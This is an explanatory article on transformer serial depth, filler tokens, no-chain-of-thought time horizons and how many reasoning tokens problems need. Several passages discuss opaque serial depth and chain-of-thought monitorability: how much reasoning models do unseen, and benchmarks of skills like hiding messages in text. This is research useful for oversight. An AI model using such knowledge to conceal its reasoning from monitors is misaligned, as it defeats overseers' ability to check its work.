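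Pfau and colleagues knew that dots can't let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, but they didn't know whether dots would let it solve every problem in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that blank tokens like these do, if their number can grow as a polynomial in *n*. In the proof, each blank token stands for one way of choosing several positions in the input. For 3SUM, that would mean one token for every choice of three positions, or about *n*³ tokens. The proof again assumes an idealized form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the result changes little with the type of attention or the width of the model. Numerical precision does matter, since padded transformers reach AC⁰ with fixed precision and TC⁰ with growing precision.

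The same 2025 proof covers a transformer that runs some of its layers several times within a pass. If the number of repetitions grows with log *n*, a padded transformer can compose the list of rearrangements and find routes along one-way roads. Repeating layers adds serial depth without written tokens. But even if the number of repetitions grows as some power of log *n*, the model can solve only problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Most theorists believe this excludes some problems in P, all of which can be solved with a polynomial number of written steps.

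Large commercial models gained nothing from filler dots when Pfau and colleagues wrote, but that has since changed slightly. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions that combine two facts. On one task, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler had no effect when it came before the question, because filler tokens can't attend to text that comes after them.

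### What the theorems leave open

The results about TC⁰ describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, but every real model has an input limit. Qwen3-8B can take at most 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so composing in pairs would need at most 17 rounds for any list of tables that fits, and the model's 36 layers might well have room for them. The theorems don't rule this out, because they show only that no fixed number of layers is enough for every input length, if the usual conjectures hold. That is a much weaker claim than that a given model must write out its steps for a given problem.

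A second weakness is that the argument relies on those conjectures. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, though this could change quickly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had just settled several old questions in the field. One of the proofs gives a lower limit on the work needed to multiply matrices, and he had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Part of the case for written steps doesn't depend on a conjecture, though. Theorists proved long ago that parity is outside AC⁰, so a transformer with fixed precision can't compute it at every length in one pass. It has also been proved that such a transformer can compute parity if it writes a token for each bit.

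The theorems also concern what a transformer could do with some choice of weights, which training may not find. For example, a transformer with log₂ *k* layers can find the parity of *k* bits in one pass by combining bits in pairs, so 8 bits take 3 layers. But if the model must also discover which bits count, training on questions and answers alone provably fails with any reasonable amount of data. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer learns the task if training starts with all the intermediate results written out and then blanks them, one level of pairs at a time. The final model writes none of these results, so in this case the written steps were necessary only for learning the method.

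Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorems don't imply that a transformer needs written steps to compute 17 × 24, or a much longer product. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that experiments suggest transformers do need them for multiplication and parity. Membership of TC⁰ is therefore a poor guide to what a trained model can do without written steps.

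Nor do written steps guarantee success. The proofs use weights that direct attention to exactly the right token every time, and trained weights are slightly off. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that these small errors add up over long, repetitive tasks until the model writes a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r*, and a number *q* for how many kinds of wrong token are plausible. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

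accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (*r* · *c*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, for example, a model would be right 98% of the time on tasks of length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The researchers tested their formula on three reasoning models from 2025, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. All three models wrote out their reasoning, so a lack of serial depth can't fully explain their mistakes.

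Finally, the constructions show one way tokens could carry a computation. Trained models may use tokens differently, since chatbots aren't trained to write down the moves of a Turing machine.

### Measuring the depth of a real model

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to count serial steps in a particular model rather than describe how they grow. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, the tokens count as interpretable and the activations don't, so the measure covers the work done in one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

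The count treats the network as a circuit in which each gate takes at most two numbers. Multiplying two numbers adds 1 to the depth, and adding up *m* numbers in pairs adds log₂ *m*, rounded up. Take a toy network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
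- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them up in two rounds and applies the function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9, which is an upper limit because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. Finding the shallowest one is usually infeasible.

For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the limits range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, so going from about a thousand tokens to 131,072 raises the limit by only 140. Changing the design matters far more. If a model fed activations that people couldn't interpret back to its first layer in place of tokens, the depth would be multiplied by the number of steps. A thousand such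 steps in the largest Gemma 3 would raise the limit to more than 11 million. A memory of activations that persists from one conversation to the next would remove the limit.

Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, have since made the definition stricter. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, lists of *d* activations and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

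depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Qwen3-32B, with its 64 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers, and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 64 × (52 + 17 + 17), or about 5,500. The two groups allow different kinds of gate, so this figure isn't comparable with those for Gemma 3. It also doesn't mean that the model can take 5,500 steps of reasoning in its head. Each layer accounts for 86 of these operations, so if a table lookup takes one layer, the limit is 64 lookups in a row.

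Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Companies have mostly gained serial computation by having models write more. Outsiders have little evidence about the depth of closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

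A model's depth limit depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and then revises the draft over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) put its limit at 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes from one revision to the next, and at 23,571 if they can. The limit for a comparable ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's limit is therefore 28.6 times as high under the first assumption and about the same under the second.

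Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this decision largely to judgement, helped by tests of how well people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text. Sheffield and colleagues use a fixed rule because they want a figure that a company could work out before training a model. Under this rule, tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned to use them by imitating human text or other human-readable material. They no longer count if someone has since added tokens without a human meaning or trained the model to use the existing ones as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the count, so the measured depth would stay the same even if that training turned the model's reasoning into gibberish.

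## How much can models do without writing steps?

A model's serial depth limits what it can do in one pass. To measure how much a trained model does within that limit, researchers stop it from writing any reasoning and see which problems it can still solve. They often report the result as a no-reasoning time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without reasoning tokens. In spring 2026 the longest horizon was about three minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, it is probably several times longer.

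### Competition problems without any working

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 907 mostly easy competition problems. About two-thirds came from an American contest for middle school students. Each prompt began with ten sample problems followed only by their answers, and told the model to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so the model had only the answer left to write.

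In one problem, the model has to find how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right but miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are 8).

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the whole set. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, it did slightly better and solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes of human time. These ratings are the weak point of the result, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME qualifier.

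A model could also score well by remembering answers from its training data. Greenblatt had first tried past problems from better-known contests, including the AIME, and Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of them without reasoning. It did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, as we would expect if it were remembering answers rather than calculating them. He therefore collected the 907 problems from more obscure or easier contests, where the model's success fell as the problems got harder. He still thinks memorization may have affected the scores.

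### A doubling every year

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) extended Greenblatt's approach to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. The 43 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and several skills that matter for safety, such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from reasoning before they answered.

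The team defined a task's length as the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, and for others they ran small trials with people. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, with real human times in its prompt as a guide. For each model they then fitted a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. It can take the form

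success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is ½, so the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. Across all 14 models, the trend was for the horizon to double every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the team left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times. In individual subjects, it ranged from 246 to 387 days.

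A second scale measures a question's difficulty in model tokens instead of human time. The team had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This token count doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days, which is narrower than on the human-time scale. Growth was similar on both scales, so the trend is less likely to come from bad guesses about human speed.

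Models improved faster when they could write out their reasoning. In an earlier study of software tasks, the evaluation group METR found that the time horizon with reasoning doubled every 182 days. That is about twice as fast as the trend without written reasoning. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

Their figures are a lower bound on what models can do without writing steps. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so the format may be awkward for them, and better prompts might improve their results. But some of the questions test factual recall, which takes a model little reasoning however long a person would need. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

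### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Astra seems to have passed the 2028 forecast within months. In September 2026 the same team published *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, based on 37 of the benchmarks. They instructed Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and OpenAI's software reported that it had used no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, but its gains varied widely:

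| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | Not measurable |
| Patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% | Not measurable |
| Harder grid patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

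An overall horizon is hard to calculate because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. If a model gets nearly everything right, the curve has no downward slope to fit. The direct calculation gave 2.5 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. They also removed the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied, which gave 9.2 minutes. That is probably too low, since it discards the tasks that Astra does best. Overall, they judge that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

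The upper end depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. With three of them instead of ten, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate rises to 43 minutes and its interval extends to 5 hours. One reader objected that the fitted curve gives no reason to expect zero success on tasks that long. The team replied that Astra already does badly at some short puzzles, such as KenKen, so it would surely fail some longer ones, though they admitted that the method wasn't very principled. The curve also fits the assumed zeros poorly. With *h* = 18.7 minutes and the team's fitted *k* of 0.554, the formula predicts 26% success on two-hour tasks, where the team had entered zero.

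The low end is better supported. Even the 9.2-minute estimate is above the 7 minutes that the team had forecast for 2028.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately measured Astra on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's result as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would take more than three years. The institute had little time for the tests and warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than its predecessors with reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers that setting.

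Astra is unreliable even on tasks shorter than its 50% time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its success rate is already down to 80% on tasks that take a person 1.5 minutes, even with the imaginary benchmarks included. The rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so Astra fails some quick tasks and solves some that would take a person hours.

### Questions with several steps

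Newly written questions are a useful check on memorization because the model can't have seen them in training. In multi-hop questions, each step depends on the answer to the previous one. In one set, the model must recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Harder versions each add a step by referring to Belgrade less directly, first as the capital farthest down the Danube, then with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm, and finally with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace.

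In an informal test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each version 20 or 50 times without reasoning tokens:

| Where the question starts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of the test's 24 questions, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole jump between the two models. But Astra succeeded less often as the chain got longer, and someone who knew the facts could probably answer even the last version within two minutes. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model took every step. For example, it might connect Einstein directly with the Danube, without going through Ulm.

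Astra does better when it doesn't have to supply the facts itself. In the lookup task from the first table, it followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. It could do this in four rounds by combining the links in pairs. That shortcut is harder to use on the Belgrade questions, because the model would have to work on the later steps before it had identified the city or inventor they were about.

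### Repeating the question

Filler tokens didn't help older models, but Greenblatt found that they help many recent ones. When he put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, Opus 4.5's score on the 907 problems rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well, as did stating the problem five times. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

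Repeating the question may help because a model can attend only to earlier text. When it first processes the opening words, it has not yet seen what the problem asks for. Every word in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. Like filler, the repetition allows more parallel computation but does not increase the number of steps the model can carry out in sequence.

Arithmetic seems well suited to filler and repetition, because a model can work out separate brackets of an expression at the same time. On expressions with five to seven operations, giving Opus 4.5 ten copies of the problem raised its accuracy from 47% to 60%. Most of the competition problems also involve some arithmetic, and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that filler and repetition help only with that part.

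The effect varies by model. On the same kind of expression, repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 68%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 32%. Neither helped GPT-4. For the models that benefited from repetition on the competition problems, Greenblatt estimates that it lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, roughly the gain that the yearly doubling would produce in five months.

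Astra gained more in competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by about 12 percentage points, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. It made little difference on most other tasks, several of which Astra had already nearly mastered. On one set of questions about scheming, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points. A time horizon measured without filler can therefore understate what a model could do with a long prompt, at least in mathematics.

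### Human minutes and serial depth

Half an hour of human thinking includes steps that Astra can skip, so Astra does not repeat all of it in a single pass. In the octopus problem, a student may spend most of the three or four minutes looking for a method, and perhaps counting a few cases by hand to check it. After that, only two multiplications remain. A model that recognizes the type of problem can skip the search. It may also be able to try several approaches in parallel, which a person has to do one after another.

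KenKen is the opposite case. The solver fills a grid so that the numbers in each group produce a given total, and each deduction often depends on the one before. People solve small grids quickly, but Astra's horizon was only 15 seconds. So a task that takes a person little time can still be hard to do in one pass, while a much longer task may be easy if it depends mainly on knowledge or on work the model can do in parallel.

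The scale based on o3-mini's tokens has the same limitation. It measures how much writing a stronger model can do without, but not how many steps that model carries out internally. If each step in a calculation needs its own layer, a model with 100 layers can't do 1,500 dependent steps in one pass. So when GPT-5.5 answers a question without writing steps and o3-mini wrote 1,500 tokens for it, either many of those tokens weren't necessary or GPT-5.5 found a shorter route.

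Depth also doesn't seem to be the main cause of the long-term trend. GPT-5.5 came out about three years after GPT-4, enough time for the horizon to grow eightfold at the average rate. Yet OpenAI's current models are reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Most of the growth must therefore have come from how models use their layers. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth and no-reasoning ability separately.

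Ordinary training on text is one likely source of the growth. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after this first stage of training can later do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The link makes sense because the model has to make each prediction in a single pass. Useful computation within that pass lowers perplexity, so this training directly rewards reasoning that isn't written out.

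That doesn't explain why Astra improved so suddenly. Sheffield and colleagues consider it unclear why its reasoning is less informative, but think the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant cause. If so, Astra would be an exception to the earlier pattern, in which horizons grew with little change in depth. Results for models released after Astra could help settle this, but no horizon figures for them seem to be public as of early December 2026.

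## How many reasoning tokens does a problem need?

A question that takes o3-mini 1,500 reasoning tokens may take GPT-5.5 none, so the number a question needs depends on the model. But if tokens carry state from one forward pass to the next, some problems should need a minimum number of them, and larger versions should need more. Theorists have proved such minimums for a few simple tasks. Experimenters have estimated them for exam questions, and models usually write far more tokens than those estimates.

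### Minimums that grow with the input

To work out whether 10110 contains an odd number of 1s, a model can write the running result after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. This takes one token per bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to *N*, the length of the input, however the model writes the steps. Their proof covers a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the position that matches best.

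The proof works by fixing some input bits at values that always attract the model's attention. Each activation then depends on only a handful of the other bits, however long the input is. Fixing a few more bits for each written token determines that token. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than *N*, this determines every token, including the answer, while many input bits are still unfixed. That can't happen with parity, since changing any one of the unfixed bits changes the answer. Parity's dependence on every bit would not be enough to prove this on its own. Whether a string is all 1s also depends on every bit, yet a single attention head can decide it by looking for a 0.

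Amiri and colleagues used the same method on three other tasks. Constant factors are left out of this table:

| Task | Fewest tokens possible | Best method they found |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N* | *N* log *N* |
| Finding a route through *V* towns joined by *E* one-way roads | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

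For multiplication, the method taught in schools takes about *N*² tokens, so a model that copies it writes far more than it has to.

Because the result omits constant factors, a model may be able to skip some steps. The team trained small transformers to compute parity while writing out only every second or third running result, and they still succeeded on inputs of up to 500 bits. With larger gaps they began to fail. Rows of dots helped much less, and the team proved that their simplified transformer would need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in *N*.

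A different simplification gives different minimums. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits how much information can pass from one part of the text to the rest each time the model produces a token, but not how much the model can compute within each part. Parity then needs no reasoning tokens, because the first part only has to pass on one bit, which records whether its number of 1s is odd or even. Deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s still takes a number of tokens proportional to the input's length, because the count of 1s can grow too large for any fixed number of bits. Following a chain of *k* lookups takes at most about *k* tokens, however long the table is.

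Tomlinson and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 on three tasks for which the minimum number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to the size of the input: comparing the number of 1s and 0s, finding numbers that add up to a target, and finding a route. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly. The team also switched off the built-in reasoning and told the model to reason in its reply, in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the last two tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words were enough even for the largest inputs. The researchers concluded that the model's usual reasoning was longer than necessary. On the first task, GPT-5.2 often gave a wrong total without counting the items one at a time.

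If the minimum number of reasoning tokens a task needs grows with its input, a method that halves the reasoning might work at every input size, but a fixed limit, such as 1,000 tokens, must eventually fail. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports this pattern in openly available reasoning models, which benefited less from a chain of limited length as the input grew.

### Running a program in tokens

A minimum is the number of tokens a model can't avoid writing. To find out how many tokens are enough, theorists design a way for a model to run any computer program by writing out its steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's design simulates a Turing machine, whose head may have to travel a long way to reach a piece of data. An ordinary computer can go straight to any memory cell, so it can sort *n* items in about *n* log *n* steps, while a Turing machine simulating it may need *n*² log *n*.

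*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) has the model imitate an ordinary computer directly. After each instruction, the model writes in binary the address of the memory cell that changed, then the cell's new value. To read the cell later, the model uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address. If addresses and values have *w* bits, an addition or comparison takes about *w* tokens and a multiplication or division about *w*².

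For a program of a million steps, *w* is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the program would take 20 million tokens without multiplication and up to 400 million with it, compared with as many as a trillion through a Turing machine. For programs without multiplication or division, the new method uses as few tokens as possible up to a constant factor, because writing a *w*-bit number in a fixed vocabulary takes about *w* tokens.

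But the proof requires a model whose lists of activations grow as the program gets longer. Proofs for a model of fixed size add either a recurrent layer to the transformer or a way to feed activations back in along with the tokens. Nobody yet knows whether a plain transformer of fixed size can do the same.

### Estimating the minimum for a question

An exam question has no input length to vary, so the minimum number of reasoning tokens it needs has to be estimated by experiment. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested five models from 2024 on three sets of mathematics questions, with 31 different instructions on how to reason. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on one set.

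| Instruction | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Only use bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

When the team plotted accuracy against length, the results for nearly all the instructions fell close to a single curve. Accuracy depended more on how much a model wrote than on whether it wrote in sentences, equations or Chinese.

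Lee and colleagues explain the curve with a threshold for each question, which they call its token complexity. Their hypothesis is that a model answers correctly if it writes at least that many tokens and incorrectly if it writes fewer. To estimate the threshold, they try each length the model actually produced and keep the one that sorts right answers from wrong ones best. Suppose six attempts at a question turn out like this:

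| Tokens | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

A threshold of 60 tokens fits five of the six results, more than any other threshold. On one real question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, which fit the results for 29 of the 31 instructions.

On average, the best threshold accounted for 90% to 97% of the results, depending on the model and the question set. Part of this success is automatic, because if a model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, some threshold will fit perfectly whether or not length matters. The thresholds are also specific to each model, and a model trained to reason briefly might need fewer tokens.

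The thresholds give an estimate of how short reasoning could be. A model that wrote exactly the threshold for every question it could solve, and nothing for the rest, would reach its highest possible accuracy with an average of

(1 ÷ *n*) · Σ τᵢ  (over the questions it can solve)

where *n* is the number of questions and τᵢ is the threshold for question *i*. For GPT-4o on the questions in the first table, this comes to 121 tokens, about a fifth of the 586 it wrote when thinking step by step. Across all the models and question sets, step-by-step reasoning was between 2.6 and 11.2 times as long as the estimated minimum. Asking for concise reasoning shortened it by a factor of 1.5 at most.

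A model could use the minimum only if it knew in advance how many tokens each question needs. Asking GPT-4o to first guess this number worked slightly worse than telling it to ignore grammar. Lee and colleagues got much closer to the minimum by having the model answer immediately and reason only if that answer was wrong, but this requires a perfect way to check answers.

### When more tokens help, and when they don't

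Models trained to reason are often more accurate when they write more. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. Developers now offer effort settings that make a model reason for longer. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. GLM-5.3 goes from 31.4% to 34.5% on a coding test when it writes about 75,000 tokens per task instead of 50,000.

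Reinforcement learning also tends to make reasoning longer, as it did for R1-Zero. *When2Think* (2026) compared versions of Olmo-3, an open model, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than those trained on worked examples but were only modestly more accurate. Reasoning probably gets longer because the training rewards every token in a correct response, including the useless ones.

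The result is often called overthinking. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that early reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary models to add 2 and 3. The problem persisted in 2026, when *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had settled on its final answer. In most of these tokens, the model rechecked, reworded or rederived what it had already written.

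Extra reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probabilities added. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

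Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning or let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter and longer attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in accuracy on the counting questions, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only in the comparison of repeated attempts. An attempt may run long because it has gone wrong, so this drop doesn't prove that length caused the errors. Asking for a certain amount of reasoning gives better evidence, and in those tests the results depended on the model. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady when the distractions were about probability and improved when they were code. Longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

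More recent work suggests that a moderate length often works best. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B did better on questions about what one person thinks another believes when its reasoning was limited to 1,500 tokens than when it had no limit or did not reason at all. The best limit varied by model and test. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a separate study, sorted questions by how often a model could solve them. Length mattered mainly for questions the model solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or just below the average length of its correct attempts. Length made little difference on easy questions, and extra tokens hardly improved accuracy on the hardest ones.

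### Why length is a poor measure of work

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* that longer responses tended to be less accurate on four difficult tests in mathematics and science. They grouped the responses of eight models and settings by length, and the average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. If every token did a similar amount of useful work, we would expect longer responses to be more accurate.

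Difficulty may explain much of this, because models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar correlation on logic puzzles and attributed it mainly to difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, while the average response across the models tested grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. But difficulty may not be the whole explanation. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, longer responses from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B tended to be more accurate on three of the four tests at its low effort setting, but less accurate on all four at its high setting.

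The same word can be useful or wasteful even within one chain of thought. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "Wait" through a single example. At token 54, it came just before the model identified its misreading of the question. At token 1,273, the model used it to return to a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

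The text alone may not show which reasoning steps matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that some steps are crucial to the answer and others can be removed. Simple classifiers could predict a step's importance from the model's activations before the model had written later steps. The activations predicted importance better than the text did. Importance had no clear relation to a step's length or position.

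*Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes measuring the work behind each token instead. The researchers convert the activations at every layer into a prediction of the next token and note the layer at which the prediction settles. Predictions of words like "and" tend to settle early, while predictions of the number after an equals sign often settle late. The share of tokens whose predictions settled only in about the last 15% of layers had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, though the relationship was weak or reversed for some models and tests.

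A longer chain of thought does not always mean that the problem was harder for the model. In experiments with mazes, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the chain's length rose with the maze's difficulty only when the maze resembled those in the training data.

Dividing accuracy by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because different failures can produce the same ratio. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split it into three parts:

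accuracy per token = (share of attempts finished × share of those that are right) ÷ average tokens

A model that runs out of tokens before it answers needs a different remedy from one that finishes with faulty logic, or one that is right but wordy. Kaiser and colleagues also use the amount of work a task requires, where it is known, as in some artificial puzzles, to separate necessary length from padding.

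### Making reasoning shorter

The easiest way to reduce reasoning tokens is to ask the model to use fewer. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore grammar, it used two-thirds fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. The same instruction cut the smaller GPT-4o mini's tokens by three-quarters, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 61%.

Developers can also penalize length during reinforcement learning. The simplest penalty gives each attempt a reward of

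reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on a Llama model with about a billion weights. On GSM8K, its average reasoning shrank from 78 to 29 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Under the formula, the average reward still rose from about 0.54 − 0.39 = 0.15 to 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.21, so training favored the shorter reasoning even though the model got more questions wrong.

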